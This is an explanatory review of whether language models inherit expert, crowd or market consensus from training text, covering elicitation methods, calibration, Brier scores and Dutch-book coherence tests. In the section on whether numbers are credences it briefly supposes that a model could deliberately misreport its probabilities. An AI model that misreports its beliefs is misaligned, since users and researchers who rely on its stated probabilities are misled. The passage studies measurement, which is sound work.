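# Do language models inherit consensus probabilities from their training text?

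## What it means for a model to inherit a consensus

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, most of which people wrote. When asked how likely it is that a disputed claim is true or that some event will happen, it will usually give a number. That number may come from the evidence reported in the corpus, and it may also come from what experts, journalists, forecasters or traders thought when they wrote. These sources are hard to tell apart because people have often looked at the evidence before forming an opinion.

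*The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists in 47 countries about where the virus behind COVID-19 came from. On average, they gave a 77% probability that it reached humans naturally, from an animal, and 21% to a research-related accident. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports a joint estimate of 74% for a natural origin from more than fifty "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting. A model that answers "about 75%" agrees with both groups, but it would also agree with someone who ignored both and reached the same figure by working through the data. Such an analysis is possible. *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (Levin, 2025), for example, compares a laboratory leak with natural transmission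 by splitting the weight of the evidence into four components.

The Democratic nomination for US president in 2028 is an example of a future event on which the consensus has shifted. In Polymarket's *Democratic Presidential Nominee 2028* market, traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if their candidate wins. After about $1.27 billion of trading, prices implied a 20.9% chance for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 15.8% for Jon Ossoff and 14.6% for Gavin Newsom. *AOC and Ossoff Overtake Newsom in 2028 Democratic Presidential Nominee Prediction Markets* (Evans, 2026) reported on 26 August 2026 that the other two had passed Newsom, who used to lead. If a model's training text stops in the spring of 2026 and the model names Newsom as the most likely nominee, its answer would fairly summarize what traders thought that spring, but a user who asks in December couldn't tell from the answer that it was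 out of date.

### From text to probabilities

In pretraining, the model repeatedly receives the beginning of a passage from the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token the author wrote. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.11 for 90%. Over a large corpus, the average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often writers continue similar passages with each token. If nine in ten writers who begin "The virus came from" go on to mention animals, the ideal prediction is 90%, regardless of where the virus came from.

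The frequency with which text mentions an event can differ greatly from the probability of the event itself. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, give everyday examples. Text about coin tosses mentions heads more often than tails, and models favor heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so models associate bananas with green. The two quantities match only if the corpus reports events accurately and in proportion to how often they occur. A similar gap can arise for disputed claims, such as the shape of the Earth. A model that reproduced American opinion, as measured by a 2022 survey, would answer "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% of the time, and express uncertainty the rest of the time, but 10% is not a sensible degree of belief in a flat Earth.

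Developers then train the model further, on sample answers and on rewards that reflect which answers people prefer. This post-training changes what the probabilities mean. The reward is highest when the model always gives the best-scoring reply, so its probabilities concentrate on one answer, although developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best prediction is always heads, so the token probabilities no longer reflect the 60%. A user who wants that figure has to ask the model to state it. Wagner and Abend regard such a verbalised probability as the only common kind of output meant to match the probability of an event. But a model can also learn these figures as strings of text, because people have written "77%" next to one claim and "21 cents" next to a candidate's name.

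The climate scientist Hausfather (2025) argues in *Consensus machines* that pretraining gives common and consistent answers a high starting probability, post-training collapses many plausible replies into one safe reply, and documents retrieved when a question is asked can override outdated information from training. He adds that the resulting "consensus" is what the data and later training make most likely, not a vote of experts. His evidence is that models, including xAI's Grok, give mainstream answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution even to users who hope for something else. On those subjects, however, expert opinion agrees with the evidence, so his observation cannot show whether models inherited the consensus or somehow weighed the evidence themselves.

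### Credence, consensus and the scoring of forecasts

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Here, a language model's credence means whatever probability a stated procedure obtains from it, whether or not the model has degrees of belief.

A consensus is the prevailing view of a named group at a named time. The COVID-19 survey gives an expert consensus of February 2024, but it is less definite than it sounds, because the mean probability of a natural origin was 77% while the median was 90%, and one expert in five put the chance of some other origin at 50% or more. Good Judgment's figure is a crowd consensus of March 2024. A media consensus is what news outlets treat as settled or as outlandish. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted in an explainer that people had until recently largely viewed a laboratory origin as implausible,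 so opinion has changed.

A market consensus is a price. *2028 Democratic Presidential Nominee Odds Shift After Midterms* (Stern, 2026) reports that the front-runner for the nomination stood at 22% on the exchange Kalshi on 4 November 2026. Groups can disagree at nearly the same time. Polymarket's prices put Ocasio-Cortez ahead of Ossoff, while *Beyond AOC and Newsom* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Ossoff led in some early polls after the midterm elections. The claim that a model "follows the consensus" on the nomination is therefore vague unless it specifies which consensus.

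Two measures of forecasting quality recur in this field. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the claims to which it gives 70%, about 70% turn out true, and likewise at every other level. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. For two forecasts, one of 0.8 for an event that happens and one of 0.3 for an event that does not:

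(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Brier score = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Neither this score nor calibration shows where a probability came from. A model that copied Polymarket's prices exactly would get the same score as Polymarket and be equally well calibrated.

### A definition of inheritance

A model inherits a consensus about a claim if changing the opinions expressed in its training text, while keeping the reported evidence fixed, would change the model's credence in the claim by more than those opinions justify as evidence.

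The last condition does most of the work, since opinion can be evidence. The usual way to express its worth is in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. Suppose that opinion shifts in favour of a claim, from s₀ to s₁, while the reported evidence stays the same. A sound reasoner should then multiply the odds by

V = [P(s₁ | true, E) / P(s₁ | false, E)] ÷ [P(s₀ | true, E) / P(s₀ | false, E)]

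V measures how much stronger the new state of opinion is than the old one as evidence for the claim. If the people who changed their minds know nothing beyond what E already contains, and are no better than the reasoner at weighing it, V is 1 and the credence should not move. If they have seen unpublished data, V may be large. Suppose V is 2 and the model's credence starts at 50%. The odds should double, which raises the credence to 67%. If the model goes to 83% instead, it has multiplied the odds by 5, and the extra factor of 2.5 is inheritance.

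This definition is much easier to state than to apply, because V is hardly ever known outside experiments in which researchers invent the facts and set V themselves. Researchers who study a real topic such as COVID-19 have to argue about what V is.

Evidence tracking, by contrast, means that a model's credence changes with the strength of E even when S stays the same. A model can both inherit a consensus and track evidence, and a single credence isn't enough to tell which it has done. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why with coins. An observer who starts with no preference and has seen k heads in n tosses should expect heads next with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 50% after one head in two tosses and also after twenty heads in forty. One more head raises the probability to 60% in the first case but only to about 51% in the second. The amount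 of evidence behind a credence therefore shows only in how the credence responds to new evidence.

Li and colleagues then ran the test on nine open-weight models, with the evidence in the prompt. A sound reasoner would give a list of 64 tosses and a one-line summary of them the same weight. Judging by their estimates, the models gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses, depending on the model, and the summary the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, they gave both forms the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, however, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found that larger models in five pretrained families updated on evidence in the prompt more consistently with the theorem. So models do respond to evidence, at least when it is in the prompt,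 but how much they respond can depend on its wording.

Copying from the prompt is one of three things that look like inheritance but are distinct from it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts attributed to made-up sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts, but repeating the less trusted source's version could reverse the preference. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models' choices change when several reports go back to one observation. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shifted by 70 percentage points, and those of GPT-6 Sol by 0.7 points. These are real weaknesses, but they depend on reports that an experimenter can delete from the prompt, while inheritance concerns the credence that remains without them.

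Justified deference is harder to separate. A reader who knows no virology is right to move towards 77% on learning what 168 specialists think, and a model that moves equally far is not making a mistake. How far they should move depends on how independently the specialists reached their views. Ackerman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between specialists who were familiar with at least four of the main studies and those who knew fewer. The studies may be so clear that knowing a few is enough, or some specialists may have deferred to others, in which case the 168 answers are weaker evidence than 168 independent assessments would be.

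Finally, a model and the experts may agree because both respond to the same evidence. This could explain nearly every case of agreement without inheritance, and agreement alone can never rule it out.

### One study in ninety articles

A small example shows how much the explanations can differ. A claim starts with a probability of 50%. One study then finds a result that is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The corpus contains 100 articles about the claim. Ninety repeat the study and reject the claim, and the other ten support it but offer no evidence.

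Sound updating multiplies even odds by 1/4, which gives odds of 1 to 4 and a credence of 20%. The number of articles plays no part. A model that counted articles would find ten in a hundred on the claim's side and answer 10%. A model that took the repeats for three independent studies would multiply by 1/4 three times, reach odds of 1 to 64, and answer about 1.5%. (Taking all ninety for independent studies would give roughly one in 10⁵⁴.)

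If the coverage changes to 50 articles on each side but the study stays the same, the counting model moves to 50% while the sound answer stays at 20%. This shift is inheritance as defined above, because E has not changed and the extra articles add no evidence. With 80 articles against and 20 in favour, the counting model answers 20%, which is correct by accident. One correct answer therefore doesn't show which method produced it, and article-counting can be too cautious as easily as too bold.

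It takes many resolved questions to detect the mistake from outcomes. If the true probability of each claim is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and one who says 10% has 0.17. It would take about 250 resolved questions for a gap that small to reach twice its standard error. Even for the answer of 1.5%, it would take about 75 questions.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article in another outlet. They consider this a lower bound because their sample left out many of the matching articles. In a labelled subset, most of the copies came from news agencies, sister papers under one owner, or syndication. They then showed models false reports about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. When the models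 saw three identical reprints instead of one report, the share of false claims they accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Meta's Llama 3.2, from 21% to 90% for Microsoft's phi4, and from 64% to 76% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the Gemini increase was not statistically significant. When a note explained that the reprints were one wire story, Gemini rejected or declined to endorse every false claim, but the note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4.

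The problem is subtler in scientific papers, because one trial often yields several publications. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the main report of a migraine trial, followed by a later analysis of the same trial. The model was right ten times out of ten when asked directly which of two papers came from an independent trial. But when asked in a separate session to combine the evidence, it marked the later analysis as independent support five times out of five. The result was the same with papers from two other drug trials. In later tests, GPT-5.5 stopped making the error when instructed to group papers by trial. Three trials are a small sample, but they show that a model can recognize that two papers share a trial and still count them as independent evidence.

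A repeated report usually adds at least a little evidence. A second paper on the same patients may include a longer follow-up, and an editor who reprints a story may have made a phone call to check it first. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) covers these intermediate cases, using reports from one source at four levels of dependence, with an exact Bayesian answer for each.

All of this concerns evidence in the prompt. A result from Metales and colleagues suggests caution in assuming that repetition acts the same way in training. In a simulated news stream, they trained one small model on every copy of every claim and another on each claim once. The first absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people and the second 83%, a difference within the margin of error. Once a model had absorbed a lie, ten more copies had almost no effect. But they scored only whether the lie became the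 model's top answer, so they would have missed a rise in credence from 60% to 95%. The training also replayed accepted claims, so the second model saw some claims more than once.

### The argument for inheritance, premise by premise

The case for inheritance is short:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text.
2. Text about disputed questions expresses opinion.
3. So a model's credences on disputed questions mirror the opinion in its text.

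Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. Models now go through further training, which could change the opinions they learned from that text, for example by rewarding correct forecasts. Experiments that train models on outcomes test how strong this effect is.

The proportion of opinion in training text varies by subject. A corpus contains plenty of evidence about the spread of a virus in Wuhan, along with many people's views of it. It can contain polls, fundraising totals and voting records relevant to who will win a nomination in 2028, but the rest of the text on that question is mostly speculation.

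The inference is the weak step in this argument, because predicting text well might require more than tallying opinions. A scientific paper sets out data and then draws a conclusion, and a model that predicts the conclusion from the data has to do something close to weighing the data. Most of the evidence on inheritance bears on this step. It comes from experiments that alter the training text, studies of contested science, comparisons of errors, changes in the knowledge cutoff (the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing), and comparisons with market prices.

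Two studies show that models do not simply adopt the most frequent statement in their training text. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to recognise kinds of writer, including a reliable kind, and answer as such a writer would. When they trained the model Alpaca on truthful answers to one set of questions, the share of truthful answers to factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers cut it to 10%. Little knowledge could have carried over between the questions, so the training must have changed something more general than individual facts. However, they define "truthful" text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field agree on, so a model that passes their test may have swapped the majority's view for the experts' view. That could be justified deference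 or inheritance from a better-informed group.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested small models in a setting without experts. He trained them from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% on it, and smaller models showed no such preference. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the preference vanished at every size, with 49% for the largest of these models. So learning to predict text can make a model slightly favour the truth when the errors are random, even if the truth is no more frequent. A mistaken consensus is usually more like the consistent errors, because many sources repeat the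 same conclusion for the same reasons. These mathematical problems are very different from politics or virology, and the models did favour the truth over a different false rule that Krestnikov tested. But the result suggests that the preference for truth is weakest when many sources share the same error, which is when inheriting a consensus would do the most harm.

A model can inherit a consensus openly. It could answer that specialists in an early 2024 survey gave a natural origin 77% on average, and leave the user to decide how much weight to give that. Inheritance is silent when the model gives the number without saying whose view it reflects or what date it comes from. "About 75%" could then be the specialists' view or the superforecasters', and a bare percentage for Newsom winning the nomination might be a market price from before August 2026. Without knowing the source and date, the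 user can't judge how far to discount the number. The user may also repeat the ninety-articles mistake, counting the same opinion twice by treating the model as a second opinion alongside the experts it repeats.

### Tests that can separate the explanations

Since agreement fits every explanation, a useful test has to pull opinion and evidence apart. Four approaches can do this, with varying success.

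| Test | What inheritance predicts | What shared evidence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the corpus: change the opinion, keep the reported evidence | The credence follows the opinion | The credence stays where it was |
| Vary the cutoff: compare models whose text ends at different dates | The credence moves when opinion moves, with or without new evidence | The credence moves when new evidence arrives |
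| Find cases where the consensus was wrong | The credence sides with the consensus against the evidence then available | The credence leans towards that evidence |
| Compare errors | The model misses where the group missed, in the same direction | Errors coincide mainly where the evidence misled everybody |

Experiments that vary the training corpus come closest to the definition, because the experimenter controls both E and S. In an early example, *Layer of Truth* (2025), models preferred the false answer 5 to 9% of the time when 10% of the relevant text in further training was false, and more than 55% of the time when nearly all of it was. But a flat assertion is both opinion and testimony, so this design does not isolate S. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) comes closer to isolating it, because its training text expresses attitudes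 instead of evidence. The models' answers shifted by roughly 14 to 23 points.

Comparing models with different training cutoffs doesn't easily separate the effect of evidence from the effect of opinion, because the two tend to change together and a model trained on newer text has seen both. The method needs a period in which only one of them changed. The changing reputation of the laboratory hypothesis is a candidate only if someone can show that the evidence stayed the same over that period.

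Cases where the consensus was wrong are easy to misread. If the experts were wrong because the available evidence was misleading, a sound reasoner would have been wrong too, and so would a sensible layman who deferred to them. The case is informative only if the corpus already contained enough good evidence against the consensus to outweigh the experts' authority, and the model sided with the consensus anyway. To avoid hindsight, the researcher has to show that the evidence was this strong using only what was in print at the time.

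Comparing errors is the easiest of the four methods because it requires no access to the training text, but its results are also the most open to other explanations. A model and experts may err on the same questions because those questions are hard. Models also resemble one another because they learn from overlapping text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that three agents from one model family may supply much less independent information than a reader would expect from three messages. Shared errors are stronger evidence of inheritance when they are peculiar. If experts greatly overstated one probability and understated a similar one, and a model does the same, difficulty alone is a poor explanation.

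## How a probability is obtained from a language model

All four tests compare one credence with another, so their results depend on elicitation, the procedure for obtaining a probability from the model. Several procedures exist, and they can give very different probabilities for the same model and claim.

### Methods of elicitation

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 1, called a verbalised probability. Any model can supply one, even if its developer gives access only to the text it writes. But a model normally chooses each token at random, in proportion to the token's probability, so the same prompt can produce 0.7 once and 0.8 the next time. Researchers therefore often ask repeatedly and average the answers. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) averages five replies per case.

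Researchers can avoid the random draw by reading the token probabilities directly. They phrase the claim as a yes-or-no question and read the probability that the next token is "Yes". Some of the probability always goes to tokens other than "Yes" and "No", so researchers often divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

A researcher without access to token probabilities can ask the yes-or-no question many times in fresh sessions and count the answers. Ninety "Yes" answers in 100 then suggest a credence of about 90%. The count depends on a setting called the temperature, T. The model computes a score x for every token and converts the scores into probabilities:

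p(token k) = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

At a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, the model samples tokens from the distribution it learned. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and near zero the model almost always picks the most likely one.

Choices can also imply a probability. If a bet wins r dollars when an event happens and loses one dollar when it doesn't, someone who cares only about the average payoff should accept whenever the probability of the event exceeds 1/(r + 1). A model that accepts at four to one and refuses at two to one therefore acts as if its credence were between 20% and 33%. The same threshold can be framed in different ways. For a threshold of 25%, *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* would offer a bet that risks 100 to win 300, or insurance that costs 100 and pays out 400. If a model accepts one and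 refuses the other, its choices depend on the framing as well as any credence.

Finally, a researcher can use a probe, a small second model that learns to predict whether a statement is true from the first model's activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an answer. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a probe needs examples that someone has already labelled true or false. Its output therefore reflects information from those labels and is hard to interpret as the model's own belief. This is a particular problem for disputed claims. If the labels come from expert consensus, the probe may pick out whichever activations best predict that consensus.

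### One question, several numbers

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether COVID-19 had a natural origin. At a temperature of 1, the model assigns a probability of 60% to "Yes", 15% to "No", 20% to "Probably", and 5% to all other tokens combined. When the researcher asks for a probability instead, the model usually replies "75%". These figures are invented.

| Procedure | Credence in a natural origin |
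|---|---|
| Ask for a probability | 75% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 60% |
| "Yes" divided by "Yes" plus "No" | 80% |
| The same, with "Probably" counted as "Yes" | 84% |
| Share of "Yes" among sampled "Yes" and "No" answers, temperature 1 | about 80% |
| The same, temperature 0.5 | about 94% |
| The same, temperature near 0 | 100% |

Halving the temperature squares the odds of "Yes" against "No", so odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. The model is the same in every row. A researcher could choose the first row to argue that the model agrees with the specialists' average of 77%, or the last row to argue that it is overconfident.

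The token probability of the same answer can change greatly with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took the answers that five small open models had given to quiz questions and measured the token probability of those answers after different prompts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Changing the prompt also affected how token probabilities compared with the models' stated confidence, mostly because of the wording of the instruction. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and quiz, it changed which of the two measures was better calibrated. A claim that token probabilities are more or less trustworthy than stated ones therefore means little without the exact prompt.

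### Predicting text and reporting a belief

These methods can disagree even in an ideal model, as the coin from Wagner and Abend that lands heads 60% of the time also shows. If the training text comes from witnesses who faithfully report every toss, a perfect text predictor gives "heads" a probability of 60%. If it comes from people who knew the bias and guessed before seeing the result, they should all have guessed heads, so the predictor gives "heads" 100%. Both are correct predictions of the text, but only the first equals the chance of heads. The gap can therefore arise in pretraining alone, before any training rewards the model for giving a single best answer.

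Most political forecasts name a likely winner without giving a probability. Ocasio-Cortez was Polymarket's favorite for the 2028 Democratic nomination, at 20.9%. If every commentator who had seen the prices named the favorite, a perfect text predictor would give her close to 100%. Asking a model "Who will win?" many times and counting its answers would give the same misleading figure. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a related difference for travel destinations. When the model named one destination at a time, its answers were concentrated on very few places, but when it was asked for the whole distribution, it gave a much wider spread.

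Wagner and Abend conclude that many studies have misread token probabilities as confidence, and that the poor calibration these studies found after post-training is unsurprising. This seems right for ordinary chat models, but a model can also be trained so that its token probabilities are forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a model so that its probability for "Yes", divided by its total probability for "Yes" and "No", would score well as a forecast.

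### Are these numbers credences?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about what such numbers mean.

Keeling and Street first claim that researchers who write that a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally. They argue that the phrase doesn't just refer to token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in facts about the world as well as in which word comes next. They also argue that researchers want more than a useful number, since many say they want honest models and recognize that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. The best reply is that some researchers plainly don't mean it literally. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treats its measurements as facts about a model's responses, which may not correspond to beliefs. Keeling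 and Street allow for exceptions, so this example narrows their claim but doesn't refute it. Either way, training text can shift a number that users act on, so the question of inheritance doesn't depend on this dispute.

The second claim is that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street use "credences" to mean real internal states that help cause behavior, as a person's degrees of belief do. They set aside models' reports about themselves, because models learn to imitate people who make such reports. Probes show that activations contain information about truth, but the state that carries this information needn't be a belief or come in degrees.

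The strongest reply is an experiment by Smolin and Wilder (2026), reported in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, which asked for probabilities, ratings, decisions and bets. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others. For the most capable models, predictions from this number ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. These results make it hard to maintain that a strong model's stated probability is just text, unconnected to anything else the model does. They do not prove that the hidden number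 is a cause inside the network, and Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs.

The third claim is that the usual methods may fail to track credences even if models have them. A single reported number depends partly on chance. The frequency of answers depends on the temperature, which the user sets. Token probabilities are assigned to words such as "Yes", and no obvious rule combines a 60% probability of "Yes" with a 20% probability of "Probably" into one credence. Keeling and Street suggest that unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1 would remove the distortion from frequencies, but they see no positive reason to think that the frequencies would then reveal a credence.

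Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were identical in all five repetitions, so chance is a small problem for at least one model. In the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one verbalised probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers together did. Yamin and colleagues ran a harder test on four medical tasks. If a stated probability included everything the model had gathered about a patient, the model's separate decision whether to diagnose the disease would add no information about who was really ill. The decisions did add information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Knowing them reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. For strong models, a verbalised probability is therefore a good but incomplete summary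 of whatever guides their decisions. Even a perfect result would not rule out the possibility that a model was deliberately misreporting.

### Coherence and Dutch books

Probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit against someone whose probabilities break these rules. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a candidate will win an election and, in a separate session, a 50% probability that the same candidate will not win. Someone who treated these as fair prices would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the candidate wins, and 50 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the candidate doesn't. A bettor could sell that person both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays off, so the bettor pays out a dollar and keeps 10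 cents whoever wins.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a Dutch book is possible exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Researchers can therefore detect mistakes by checking coherence, years before anyone knows the outcome, but they cannot establish accuracy this way. A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by 150% tomorrow is coherent, and one who answers 50% to everything passes the negation test.

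In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) generated related questions from prediction platforms and news articles and applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models. They counted a violation when the probabilities were at least as inconsistent as 50% for an event and 60% for its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on more than half of question pairs. Forecasters with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores. On questions from prediction platforms, the correlation was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities and 0.62 for all ten checks together. On questions from news articles, the correlation for all ten checks together was 0.49, but for the negation check it was −0.36, meaning that larger violations tended to accompany better scores.

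Some of the correlation between consistency and accuracy reflects general ability. The models' error rates on a college-level knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent, but this did not reliably make them more accurate. So consistency can help rank forecasters without being the cause of their accuracy.

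Andrews and Sarkar replaced separate checks with a single measure, the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar of total stakes. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a share, without naming the company, and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges. Each question went to a separate session. In one case GPT-OSS-120B gave these answers, with returns measured in standard deviations:

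- between −1 and 0: 40.00%
- between 0 and 1: 38.33%
- between −1 and 1: 81.67%

The first two ranges together make up the third, but their probabilities add up to only 78.33%, compared with 81.67% for the third. A bettor can buy the two narrow tickets for 78.33 cents and sell the wide one for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the share turns out to be, so the bettor keeps 3.34 cents on three one-dollar tickets, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The measure also gives the smallest adjustment that would restore coherence, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single probability. Here, it is enough to raise the first two probabilities by 1.1 percentage points each and lower the third by the same amount.

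Across 100 combinations of share and date, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's figure means that at least one of its probabilities typically had to move by about 20 points for the set to be coherent. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, perhaps because nobody can predict daily returns well. More coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it received all 14 questions about a share in one prompt, but people who ask for a forecast rarely supply the related questions.

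A Dutch book can also work over time, if the price a model gives a bet today differs from the price it should expect to give after the next piece of news. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives D/(1 + D) as the largest share of the model's starting wealth that a bettor could be sure to win, where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any event. If D is 25 percentage points, that share is 20%.

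Newer systems still produce forecasts that violate the rules of probability. Yuan and colleagues tested a forecaster that combined OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with news searches, on questions published between May and July 2026. For each question, they generated negations and other related questions, then trained a smaller model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them. This reduced the violations by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Replacing the forecasts with a nearby coherent set removed every violation but improved the score by only 2.8%, and without the reasoning, the trained model did no better than this simpler method. Most of the gain in accuracy came from comparing the reasoning, which suggests that each original forecast was based on only part of the information the system could find.

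### Wording, roles, refusals and scales

An event should have the same probability however it is described. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) calls this requirement extensionality and treats a failure as another kind of Dutch book, since a bettor can buy a bet on the event under the description with the lower price and sell it under the other. In *FinForesight* (2026), rephrasing financial questions without changing their meaning or the available evidence materially altered 17 to 24% of the predictions by systems built on GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but barely changed their average scores. A stable benchmark score therefore does not show that a system will give the same answer when a question is reworded.

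Irrelevant remarks in a prompt can also affect a model's probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person requesting the forecast to their prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. Incoherence increased most when the person gave a gut feeling of "around 70%" while admitting they knew little about forecasting, or said they felt optimistic. Mentions of a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% also had significant effects. Some notes raised the guaranteed profit roughly tenfold, though from a very low level. Stronger models may be less sensitive to some changes in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues told models how their probabilities would be scored. This changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as repeating the same prompt did, but it changed those of Llama 4 Scout much more.

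There is less evidence about roles. Andrews and Sarkar told every model that it was a probabilistic forecaster, so their results can't show the instruction's effect. Kim and Kang cite a 2026 finding that chat models express more confidence in their own answer than in an identical one credited to the user. In Kim and Kang's own tests, giving a model its earlier answer without saying who wrote it changed its stated confidence by at most 2.2 points, so the attribution itself may cause the difference found in 2026.

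Refusals and unusable replies can bias a result because researchers usually drop them or ask again. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases where they could read all 16 answers. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If a model tends not to give a number for controversial claims, the remaining answers will overrepresent less controversial ones.

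The answer scale also has a large effect. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models rate their confidence in answers to test questions as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78 to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68%, and was right on only 79% of those. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. Confidence in an answer is not the same as the probability of an event, but models probably round both. If so, a reply of "75%" might mean anything from about 70% to 80%, and its closeness to the specialists' 77% is weak evidence that the model learned that figure.

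### Which number could a model have inherited?

A language model may have no single credence in a claim. It tends to give certain numbers in response to certain prompts, and different prompts may draw on different people's opinions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) shows that even a perfect text predictor can be incoherent for this reason. Suppose writers in one language affirm a claim 70% of the time and writers in another affirm it 30% of the time. A perfect predictor inherits both figures, one from each group. But a user's choice of language is no evidence about the claim, so a bettor can buy a bet on it at 30 cents in one language, sell the same bet at 70 cents in the other, and keep the 40-cent difference. The same could happen within English if prompts that say "lab leak" mostly draw on newspaper commentary and prompts that say "research-related accident" mostly draw on surveys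 of specialists.

Coherence or incoherence alone does not show whether a model copied its probabilities. The models in the share-price experiment were incoherent even though the companies were anonymous, which left hardly any published opinion to repeat. A model that copied a coherent set of market prices would be coherent too. Some of the variation in a model's answers also arises after training, while the model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for probabilities after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning preceded them.

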